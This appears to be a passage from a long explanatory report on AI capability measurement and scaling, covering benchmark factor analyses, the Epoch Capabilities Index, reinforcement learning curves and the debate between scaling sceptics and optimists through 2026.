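| Work at a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| Medical questions for professionals (HealthBench Professional) | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% |

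The largest gains came on tasks where a program can usually check the result, and OpenAI says it trained the model specifically for professional environments. But the DeepSWE programming score hardly changed, even though its results are also easy to check.

Robotics results are evidence against a strict version of the explanation, in which models improve only at what they practise. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Fable 5.2 controls physical robots much better than earlier models, even on tasks it was not explicitly trained for. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for Claude Fable 5.1. Skill from other training must have carried over to some of the tasks, although the model may have practised related ones.

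### Which weaknesses does each explanation predict?

The table compares the explanations with weaknesses from 2022 to 2026. Accumulating errors have their own column because they affect both models that write out their steps and models that answer at once.

| Weakness | Text prediction | Fixed work per token | Accumulating errors | Lack of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor results on rare versions of familiar tasks | Yes | No | No | No |
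| Facts learned in only one direction | Yes | No | No | No |
| Failure on long serial problems when answering at once | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| More mistakes as written work gets longer | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Weak spatial vision | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Slow progress on work that is hard to score | No | No | No | Yes |
| No lasting memory after deployment | No | No | No | No |

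The ciphers distinguish most clearly between the explanations. GPT-4 usually decoded a shift of 3 but almost never a shift of 2, a difference that the frequency of each shift in training text can explain. The number of layers can't explain it, because decoding a shift of 2 takes no more steps than decoding a shift of 3. Nor can a shortage of possible exercises, because both shifts are easy to check and repeat.

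The cause of weak spatial vision is harder to identify. Text seldom describes a scene in enough detail to reconstruct it, and Patel's point about scarce visual material suggests that models also get too little practice. But V-JEPA 2 learned by predicting video and still scored only slightly above chance at judging physical plausibility, so learning from video was not enough by itself.

None of the explanations accounts for why Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled with small River Crossing puzzles but could solve much larger ones with a bigger boat. Length alone can't explain the difference, because the puzzles it struggled with were shorter. Both kinds are also easy to check and repeat, so those properties don't explain it either.

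Models lack lasting memory for the simpler reason that developers keep the weights fixed after release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, based on the institute's interviews, notes that current systems have no natural mechanism for continuing to learn by themselves. Better text prediction or longer reasoning would not provide one.

The supply of practice does help explain how well a model uses the memory it has. Finding an item in a long text is easy to set as an exercise and to score. In one OpenAI test, a model must retrieve the right one of eight similar items from a text of 512,000 to a million tokens. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Deciding what to write down in the first month of a job is much harder to practise, because nobody knows which notes were useful until months later. A developer can run thousands of programming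 attempts overnight, but a six-month job produces no score for six months unless someone builds a faster simulation of it.

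## Which kinds of scaling raised which scores?

If models improve mainly at what they are trained on, larger pretraining runs and more reinforcement learning should have raised different scores. Leaderboards are a poor test of this, because a new model usually differs from an old one in size, data, training method and thinking time at once. Some researchers therefore look for patterns in the scores of many models on many tests. Others compare two models, or two settings of one model, that differ as little as possible.

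### What a common factor measures

Factor analysis looks for hidden abilities that would explain why scores rise and fall together. These scores are invented.

| Model | Grammar | Facts | Planning | Lasting memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 55% | 3% | 0% |
| B | 88% | 65% | 15% | 0% |
| C | 92% | 75% | 9% | 0% |
| D | 96% | 85% | 21% | 0% |
| Average | 90% | 70% | 12% | 0% |

Grammar and facts rise in step, so their correlation is 1. Planning has a correlation of 0.8 with each of them, because B plans better than C. With a single factor, the formula for each score is

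score = test average + loading × general ability + remainder

A test's loading is how steeply its scores rise with general ability, and the remainder is the part of a score that general ability doesn't explain. If the four models have general abilities of −3, −1, 1 and 3, a loading of 2 reproduces the grammar scores exactly. Planning has a loading of 2.4, which gives B a predicted score of 9.6% and a remainder of 5.4 points.

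Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. Here, with the tests rescaled to vary equally, one such sum captures 91% of the variation in grammar, facts and planning. Yet the models average 90% on grammar and only 12% on planning. Both methods remove the averages, so tests can share a strong common factor even when their average scores differ widely. Lasting memory is excluded because every model fails that test, so its scores don't vary.

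The result also depends on which models and tests the analysis includes. Between B and C alone, planning gets worse as factual knowledge improves. Adding five more tests of factual knowledge would make the common factor look stronger without any change in the models.

### How strong is the factor in real models?

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. The journal version uses scores from March 2024. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. One general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% for people. They had also expected four narrower abilities but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

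In the same data, the models averaged 74% on Winogrande, a test of choosing which of two words completes a sentence, and 18% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Correcting for guessing lowers the Winogrande average to about 49%, still far above the GSM8K average. Even so, models that scored higher on one test tended to score higher on the other, with a correlation of 0.69.

The choice of tests probably strengthened the factor. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, which Ilić and Gignac acknowledge may have inflated the result. Three were sets of knowledge questions whose scores correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so including all three was almost like counting one test three times.

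Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found that three factors explained 82% of the variance in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They labelled the factors comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. Reasoning correlated more strongly with comprehension (0.51) than with language modelling (0.22). This result fits the distinction between formal and functional competence better than a single factor would.

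However, with so few models, a few of them can shape a factor. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 on reasoning, while the next best model scored 1.04. The statistical fit was also poor, although a second method designed for small samples produced similar factors.

More recent models show a similar mixture. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after the release of Gemini 3 in late 2025, found that one component captured about half the variance in scores on benchmarks created since 2023. A much weaker second component combined good results on agent tasks with poor results on vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models had the highest values on it. This second component was only borderline significant, and many missing scores had to be estimated from similar models.

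The correlation between benchmarks also depends on the range of models compared. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with nearly as much agreement between subjects (0.68) as within them (0.79). It cautions that benchmarks with results from many years tend to agree more. Almost any test would rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one, so two tests can agree even if the abilities they measure have nothing else in common.

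### One ability or many trained together?

A common factor could arise because models have one underlying ability that helps with everything, or because developers work on many separate abilities at the same time. Epoch AI calls these the "deep" and "contingent" explanations and notes that benchmark scores would look much the same under either. It regards the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

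Model size is another possible source of the general factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that factor analyses of language models often measure size because they don't account for it. In Ilić and Gignac's data, parameter count had a correlation of 0.54 with the general factor, so a linear relationship with size would explain about 29% of the factor's variance. Most of the variance had other sources, such as training data and methods.

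Burnell and colleagues tested whether model size helped some abilities more than others. Size had a correlation of 0.70 with comprehension, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.49 with language modelling, but the margins of error overlap widely, so the order is uncertain. The contrast was clearer for instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. It correlated positively with reasoning (0.44) and negatively with language modelling (−0.50).

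Burnell and colleagues list GPT-3 and the best InstructGPT model at 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens each. GPT-3 scored −0.02 on reasoning and the InstructGPT model scored 3.58, while their comprehension scores were much closer, at 0.69 and 1.21. Size cannot explain the jump in reasoning. Besides instruction tuning the later model, OpenAI had given its base extra training on code.

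### Predicting scores from computing power

Observational scaling laws use existing models to estimate how scores grow, which avoids training a new series of models for each experiment. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced them in 2024, using about 100 public models. They first reduced each model's benchmark scores to a few numbers representing its abilities. Within a family of models, such as Llama 2, they then fitted

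ability = a × log(training compute) + b

where a and b differ between families. A second formula, shared by all the families, turns a weighted sum of the abilities into an expected score on a new task, using an S-shaped curve. Two families can therefore follow the same path even if one needs far more computing power to reach the same point on it.

Kearns objects that the main ability extracted this way is again largely a stand-in for size, and that the method fits the known benchmarks too closely. In Kearns's alternative, size influences a set of separate abilities, which produce the scores with some measurement error. This alternative predicted results on unfamiliar tasks more accurately than the observational laws did. Both methods describe how abilities and scores vary together across public models, but neither tests what happens when only computing power changes.

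*Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025), by Nicholas Roberts and colleagues, tested whether different skills need different kinds of pretraining by training models with various combinations of parameters and data under fixed budgets of computing power. Answering knowledge questions favoured more parameters, while writing code favoured more data. This difference remained when the mixture of training text changed. The number of parameters that appeared best could change by nearly 50% depending on the test material, so a developer who optimises one average loss may be favouring some skills over others. But code is only one kind of reasoning, and the experiment did not cover planning or learning from experience.

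### One number for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. It grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which placed models and benchmarks on a common scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α how sharply the benchmark separates models. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three from the benchmark scores, then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

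The same rise in the index can correspond to very different score gains on different benchmarks. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning programs, both have a difficulty of 145.4. Moving from 140 to 150 on the index raises the expected score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the statistical model sets the spacing of the scale, so equal steps need not be equal gains in ability.

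The index is especially uninformative about abilities that all models lack. If Epoch AI added a test of lasting memory on which every model scored zero, the fitting procedure would rate the test as very difficult, and the models' scores would hardly change. In the ten-ability profile, by contrast, a zero for memory storage takes 10 points off a system's total. Epoch AI has a separate test for learning from experience, EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced it in July 2026 and reported that AI systems struggled to learn from their attempts.

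Nor can the index measure transfer, because its inputs are benchmark results, with no information about how much a model practised for them.

Separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering can show that a model is unusually good at mathematics, but not which field has improved faster since 2023. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales both indexes to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

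### Did reasoning models speed things up?

According to Epoch AI, the best reasoning models gained about 14 index points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. The best models without extended reasoning gained about 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. The fitted line for reasoning models was already 5 points higher when the first of them appeared, so scores jumped at that point and then rose faster.

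This comparison does not cleanly separate the two kinds of scaling. Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, even GPT-4.1, which answers directly. As a result, no separate line shows what models without extended reasoning achieved after February 2025. Better methods also reduce the training compute needed to reach a given capability. In related work, Epoch AI estimated that this requirement falls by a factor of about six each year.

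Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. It found no speed-up on the fourth measure, WeirdML, where models get five attempts and no outside tools, but it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data for comparison. The first three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming tasks, which are easy to check and therefore easy to train on. Reinforcement learning, the length of written reasoning and test-time compute all increased within a few months of one another, so the trend cannot show how much each contributed.

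### Pairs that change less at a time

*Generative AI Act II* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) presents the hypothesis that pretraining creates isolated areas of knowledge, later training strengthens the links between related ideas, and thinking time connects distant ones. The comparisons below test parts of it. Some change a single factor, and others change several.

| Comparison | What changed | Result |
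|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) and GPT-4.5 | Mainly pretraining, but also data and later training | Index: 129.4 to 137.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning | Index: 133.1 to 139.7 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct and Thinking (July 2025) | Later training and longer reasoning | Index: 139.0 to 144.8 |
| One reinforcement learning run at different points | Reinforcement learning compute only | Share of problems solved rises towards a ceiling |
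| Qwen3.8-27B at low and very high effort | Test-time compute only | ARC-AGI-2: 22.8% to 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Several kinds of training | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness: 7.8% to 62.7% |

GPT-4.5 is the best-known test of larger pretraining. OpenAI presented it in February 2025 mainly as a larger model trained to predict text, without extended reasoning, but did not publish its size. It scored 8 index points more than GPT-4o and about 2 points above the trend for models without extended reasoning, so larger pretraining was still raising scores. But it scored 5 points below o1, released two months earlier, and GPT-4.1 matched it about seven weeks later at a far lower price. The index does not show which abilities produced the 8-point gain. On ARC-AGI-1, base models were still doing poorly a year later.

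The models in each DeepSeek and Qwen pair share a base model, so pretraining cannot explain the gains of about 6 points. But these comparisons combine the effects of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. An updated DeepSeek-V3 from March 2025 helps separate the two, because DeepSeek improved the later training but kept the same base model, and the model still answered directly. It scored 137.1, about 60% of the way from the original V3's score to R1's. Some of the gain therefore did not require long reasoning, although the margins of error for the two versions of V3 overlap.

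Published reinforcement learning curves better isolate the effect of computing power. In Khatri and colleagues' formula, raising a score from half of the possible gain to 90% of it takes 9^(1/k) times as much computing power, where k sets the steepness of the curve. If k is 1, that is nine times as much, and going from 90% to 99% takes another 11 times as much. These curves measure success on new problems of the kind used in training, so they are good evidence that training improves the trained skill, but not that it improves vision, planning or memory. The large rise in planning scores from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 is consistent with a broader benefit, but more than one factor changed there too.

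OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra combined large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol therefore cannot be credited to any one of them, even when both models run in the same harness.

Changing one model's reasoning effort leaves its weights unchanged, so it gives the clearest evidence about test-time compute. Extra effort helped Qwen3.8-27B with the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but reasoning did little for counting or for GPT-6 Astra's judgments of reach. Effort also mattered much less on the ARC-AGI-3 games once the harness preserved Astra's reasoning.

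The most informative comparison for learning from experience is in *Learn2Play Bench*, where scores depended on whether the harness kept a record of earlier attempts. This comparison involved no scaling.

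## Does the pattern show that scaling alone will fail?

Sceptics have often taken low scores on planning, unfamiliar rules and memory as evidence that bigger models will never do these things well. A forum post, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, is a plain example. Its author's first reason is that the leading models do badly on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, two tests that people find easy. The leading models have since solved nearly all of both. The forecast could still come true, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion, but the argument is common enough to be worth taking apart:

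1. Models score low on planning, finding unfamiliar rules and learning from experience.
2. These scores have not risen with scale.
3. The cause lies in the models' design.
4. Therefore, more scale will not help.

### Testing the steps

A low score measures a particular model at a particular time. In 2023, the leading models scored low on reasoning, transfer and memory. By late 2026, the only clear weakness left was lasting learning from experience, and models improved at that too when a harness kept a record of their work.

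Lists of AI's weaknesses go out of date quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed experts and listed eight limitations. Most of the experts agreed that failure to produce original scientific insights was a major shortcoming, but OpenAI now credits GPT-6 Astra with helping to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. Other items on the list, such as difficulty coping with messy surroundings and adapting on the job, have remained more accurate.

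Whether the scores rose with scale depends on what developers scaled. Chollet's strongest evidence concerns pretraining. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path to AGI* summarises a 2025 talk in which he said that GPT-4.5, despite its size, scored only about 10% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0% on ARC-AGI-2. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose sharply only when models began to adapt to each puzzle while answering.

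Flat scores can also hide progress. If one mistake ruins a long answer, a model can get much better at each step and still fail almost every puzzle, until a further small gain makes the score jump.

Blaming the network design for a failure requires evidence about how the models work. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 share a design, yet R1 managed far more additions in one turn than V3. V3's weakness may well have come from its fixed number of layers, but R1 succeeded with the same design after training taught it to write out its steps. Frozen weights are a more serious obstacle, because a model of any size cannot store new lessons in weights that never change.

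Even a real fault in the design would not prove that more scale is useless, because enough practice might make up for it. According to Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the laboratories hope that practice on millions of checkable tasks, in thousands of simulated settings, will produce a general problem-solver that can learn whatever it needs within one long session. Patel estimated that models in training learn about a millionth as efficiently as a person, and doubted that such practice would prepare a model to run an election campaign or build a company. But he called it an open empirical question whether a trillion dollars' worth of practice settings would be enough.

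### What counts as scaling

The verdict on the argument changes with the meaning of "scaling alone".

| "Scaling alone" means | Planning and unfamiliar rules | Learning that lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | Sceptics look right: base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 | Sceptics look right: a bigger network with frozen weights stores nothing new |
| All training, plus test-time compute | Sceptics were wrong about formal planning and grid puzzles, and mostly wrong about unfamiliar games | Unsettled: models learn within a long context, but nobody appears to have tested this over months |
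| All of that, plus new harnesses and methods | Sceptics were wrong about all three | Unsettled, and hard for any result to settle against scaling |

Few people argue that pretraining alone is enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, reports that Amodei's basic view of scaling has not changed since 2017. The factors Amodei considers important are computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and range, the length of training, an objective that scales, and two technical conditions for normalising or conditioning the network. This list doesn't limit the objective to predicting text, so evidence against pretraining alone is only weak evidence against Amodei's view.

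If scaling includes all training and test-time compute, it is harder to separate its contribution from that of new methods. Reinforcement learning for long reasoning was a new method in 2024, so a sceptic can fairly say that scale alone did not produce it. OpenAI then scaled it up by greatly increasing the computing power used for it. Scaling therefore appears to explain most of the progress since 2025, but less of the progress since 2023, which includes the introduction of the method.

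The broadest meaning of "scaling" includes methods nobody has invented yet, so almost any future success would count in its favour. The distinction between scale and method could also disappear if AI systems invent the methods, as Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects. In May, he predicted in *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) that a model might train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least as a demonstration with a model below the frontier.

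Part of that has already happened. According to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained GPT-5.6 Luna by itself. If a larger model one day discovers a better way to learn, people will be able to credit the result to either scale or new ideas.

### Reading a permanent limit into a low score

In 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that no language model, not even a "GPT-5000", would ever learn that if someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too, because no text in the world explains this. Within a year, GPT-4 got the example right. LeCun may have been right that hardly anyone writes the fact down, but a model can combine many partial descriptions of how things move.

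The low scores on ARC-AGI-3 could have led to the same mistake. In July 2026, Alberto called GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% scandalously low compared with people's scores and scandalously high compared with those of other general models. He also noted that if the trend continued, models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra did so in September, in the harness that preserved its reasoning. The low score suggested that models had reached a limit, but the rate of improvement suggested they hadn't, although a trend can also flatten without warning.

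A low score alone is not enough to establish a limit. A mathematical proof would be stronger evidence, as would a score that stayed level while developers kept adding the resource in question. Both kinds of evidence apply narrowly. The proofs about transformers that answer at once do not cover transformers that write out their steps, and the ceiling on a reinforcement learning curve applies to one model and one set of training data. The case for a limit on lasting memory rests mainly on the models' frozen weights and does not depend on GPT-5's score of zero.

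### Crediting scale for other advances

It would be the opposite mistake to assume that a newer, more expensive model does better because of the expense. OpenAI's o3 used enormous computing power on ARC-AGI-1, but it had also been trained to reason at length. GPT-4.5 was a large investment without that training, and it scored about 10%. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that most of o3's advantage came from the training method and the thinking time it made possible.

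*François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* describes a talk in which Chollet argues that apparent progress in weak areas often comes from human annotators patching individual failures, which takes a lot of labour and produces brittle fixes. Patching could explain why a model solves a famous riddle but fails a reworded version. But it is a poor explanation for Gemini 3.1 Pro's 231 correct plans on new tasks with random names, because no annotator could have prepared those answers.

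Targeted practice is a more plausible source of such gains, and it needs few human corrections. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described a supply chain of companies that build settings in which AI models practise using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He thought this counted against forecasts that human-like AI was near, because developers close to a system that learned as people do would not need to teach it each office skill in advance.

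People also read too much into a single high score. In an earlier interview, Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad wouldn't simply be AGI. Sanderson answered that it would be another benchmark. Patel later called that answer wise and correct in *Grant Sanderson*.

### The sceptics' case and their record

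Chollet's case rests on a distinction between two kinds of abstraction. The first is grouping things by measurable similarity, as people do when they recognise a face, and deep learning is good at it. The second is recognising that two things have the same structure although they look different, as a programmer does when writing one sorting routine for both names and prices. Chollet holds that deep learning often fails at this second kind.

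Chollet proposes a system that works like a programmer. A neural network would suggest promising pieces of code, and a search procedure would assemble them into a program for each problem. The system would store useful pieces in a library, so each solved problem would make later ones easier. He founded a laboratory, Ndea, to build it.

Chollet's record of predictions is mixed. He was right that larger pretraining runs would not solve ARC-AGI-1. On Patel's podcast in 2024 he also doubted that methods built on language models would solve it, but they did within about two years. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling* notes that he had treated this as an empirical question.

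He also expected solving ARC to lead to more than it has. According to the announcement that launched the ARC Prize in June 2024, a solution would open up a new kind of programming, in which programs generalise perfectly and reliably. Models now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1, but they are still far from perfectly reliable.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, or explicit records of objects and rules that a system can manipulate step by step. On this view, a network that only learns statistical patterns will make mistakes in unusual situations. The failures on shifted ciphers and renamed planning problems in 2023 and 2024 fitted this view well. Marcus also made a forecast that others can check when he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on ten tasks at the end of 2024. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote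 in September that, as far as he knew, no AI had managed any of them.

LeCun objects to the design itself. He holds that transformers trained on text lack a model of the physical world, and that making them larger will not supply one. JLW Newsletter's *AGI Forecasting* summarises his argument with his comparison to a cat, which has such a model and so can find its way around a room, remember things and plan a series of movements. The poor scores on physical plausibility in 2025 partly support him. But V-JEPA 2, which learns from video in the way LeCun favours, did hardly better than the language models on the same test. The results therefore show that both approaches share a weakness, but not that his alternative fixes it.

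Ilya Sutskever's doubts carry weight because he helped make scaling the dominant strategy as OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist until 2024. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and predicted that research would matter most again from 2026. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform everything. The claim is hard to test because developers in 2026 enlarged their training runs and changed their methods at the same time.

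Some sceptics point to limits on supply rather than flaws in model design. *The End of AI Exponentiation* (Kebande, 2026) lists a shortage of good human-written text, the cost of chips, the demand for electricity and the danger of training models on other models' output. Any of these could slow scaling even if scaling works, but they are separate from the argument about low scores. Kebande offers no new measurements to show that they have begun to limit scaling. The frontier models in the paper's chart of growing computing power, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, date from 2023 and 2024.

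### What the 2025 survey asked

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey that sceptics have cited ever since. In it, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The accompanying study, led by 24 experienced researchers, listed weaknesses much like those in the numbered argument. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, these included poor long-term planning, an inability to learn continuously and the lack of a structured memory for events.

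News reports narrowed the question. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* said it was about adding computing power and data to current models, and The Decoder's headline referred to language models. "Current AI approaches" is broader than either. Respondents in early 2025 could have taken it to include the first reasoning models, which were a few months old, or to mean only pretraining, so the 76% cannot be assigned to one row of the table above. The question also concerned AGI as a whole, so rising scores on puzzles and planning do not refute the majority's view.

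The 76% also depends on who answered. AAAI (2025) received 475 responses, 67% of them from people working mainly in universities and 19% from corporate researchers. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, compared with 31% for robots and other embodied AI. If the AGI questions drew the same share as reasoning, the 76% would represent about 200 people, who were interested in the subject and perhaps had stronger views on it than their colleagues.

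In an AAAI survey, 61.8% of respondents said that at least half of a system would have to consist of symbolic techniques for it to reach human-level reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success at formal planning without tools is evidence against this view if "symbolic techniques" means logic that engineers build in, but weaker evidence if the term also covers symbols that a neural network writes for itself, such as those in GPT-6 Astra's notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

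### The case for scaling and its record

The optimists' best argument is historical. Researchers once treated grammar, translation and common sense as separate problems, each needing its own theory, but large language models made progress on all of them through the same kind of training. That history gives us reason to doubt the next claim that an ability needs a special mechanism.

Amodei applies this to memory. According to Zvi, Amodei places learning within the context window somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning, and thinks the lack of human-style learning probably doesn't matter. He also said in August 2025, as quoted by Khoja and Hiscott, that developers might train models specifically to learn from their context, or might update the weights during a conversation, and that these ideas are very close to existing ones.

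Amodei's forecasts have been bold and partly right. In 2023 he said that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation, according to a comment that quotes him on *The case for AGI by 2030*. GPT-5 came close to that in text in 2025, but it scored low on memory and vision, much of which an hour's conversation doesn't test.

Amodei later predicted a "country of geniuses" in a data centre, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. In February 2026, he gave it a 90% chance within ten years. He had also predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He said this had come true at Anthropic but not everywhere, while Zvi judged the prediction clearly wrong.

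Khoja and Hiscott make the optimistic case more precise by sorting advances into three sizes. Ordinary research and engineering bring steady improvement. A "standard breakthrough" is on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024. A "paradigm shift" reshapes the whole field, as pretrained transformers did. They thought continual learning needed one standard breakthrough and everything else needed only ordinary work. Khoja gave an 80% chance that a model would score above 95% on their ten-part profile by the end of 2030. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, had just said AGI was about a decade away.

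This position overlaps with the sceptics'. Khoja and Hiscott agree with them that existing models lack something that more of the same training will not supply. They differ from Chollet over how large that gap is and how soon someone will find what is missing. AISI found a similar overlap. It mostly interviewed people who believe that scaling language models will be enough, but some of the experts still thought AGI impossible without continual learning.

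### What people said after the results of 2026

When the best models still scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports. After GPT-6 Astra's results in September, he said that progress had been twice as fast as he predicted and brought his AGI forecast forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). Because he had said in advance what would count as progress, his revised forecast is more informative than a reaction to one impressive launch.

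He and his colleagues did not accept OpenAI's larger claim. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested people might one day see this model as the arrival of AGI. Mike Knoop, who co-founded the ARC Prize, replied that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and a set of closed games can test only a small part of that ability.

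Marcus thought Astra looked impressive and relayed reports that it was a genuine advance. He felt vindicated because the model had built symbolic descriptions of the games it was playing. He called his reaction very tentative and said the key open question was how robust this skill is. He expected many failures on open-ended practical tasks and the best results where answers are easy to check.

Marcus's claim of vindication is partly convincing. The notes look like the explicit world models he had asked for. But OpenAI has not explained how the system works, as Marcus complains, so outsiders cannot tell whether engineers built in any symbolic components. If the network learned to write such notes through training alone, the result supports his view of what good reasoning requires but weakens the view that bigger training runs cannot produce such reasoning.

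Patel's reversal is most directly relevant to the argument. In December 2025, he considered a common defence of the laboratories' strategy, which holds that task-by-task training will first produce an automated AI researcher, and that millions of copies of it will then work out how to learn from experience. He found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century.

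Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement* reports that on 13 November 2026 Patel said AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes his forecast that AI will at least match the best experts in every field by 2030. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason for changing his forecast. The new forecast does not require scale to produce efficient learning directly, because automated researchers could find a new method. Patel can therefore expect rapid progress even if the sceptics are right that existing methods are missing something.

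Ege Erdil, formerly of Epoch AI, still expects a longer wait. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* compares his earlier estimate of 30 to 35 years or more, for AI that greatly speeds up economic growth, with Matthew Barnett's 10 to 15. Both had seen the same uneven abilities, but they disagreed about whether acting as an independent agent is a much harder problem than specialised skill. If it is, success in mathematics is weak evidence of when AI will be able to run a business. Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu also discussed a wait of three more decades in an interview with Patel.

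In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He put the chance of a runaway acceleration in AI research, leading to systems better than any human expert before 2029, at about 20%. These milestones are not identical to the earlier ones, but Erdil, the most cautious of these forecasters, has cut his expected wait from some 30 years to about 14.

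Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he still predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September.

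This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that a score will stay low. It is weaker evidence about what scaling alone can do, because the forecasts were about how far AI would get by a certain date, using any method. A sceptic could accept all of Todd's results and still argue that most of the gains came from reinforcement learning, better harnesses and targeted practice.
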